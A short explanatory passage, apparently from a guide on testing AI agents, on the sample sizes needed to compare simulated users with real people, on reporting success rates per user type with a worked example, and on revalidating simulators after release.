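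A team needs about 160 conversations with people and 160 with the simulator to have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation as large as the Carnegie Mellon study's, from 63.6% to 77.8%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an inflation of 5 points, it needs about 1,400 of each. If one user in 50 tries to exploit the agent, 160 conversations will include only about three such users, so the team will have to search its records for more or ask participants to pretend to be exploitative users.

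The team should report results for each kind of person as well as on average. Suppose agent A succeeds with 82% of ordinary users and 30% of mistaken ones, while agent B succeeds with 78% and 60%. If a tenth of users are mistaken, A's average is slightly higher, at 76.8% compared with 76.2%. If a fifth are mistaken, B's is higher, at 74.4% compared with 71.6%. An average alone would hide A's weakness with mistaken users and how much the ranking depends on a guess about how common they are.

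After release, the team should repeat the comparison with real people regularly, and whenever it changes the agent or the model that plays the user. Users may have learned to write shorter requests, and drivers may have learned when the car gives way. If so, the team should update the simulated people before using them to test the next version.
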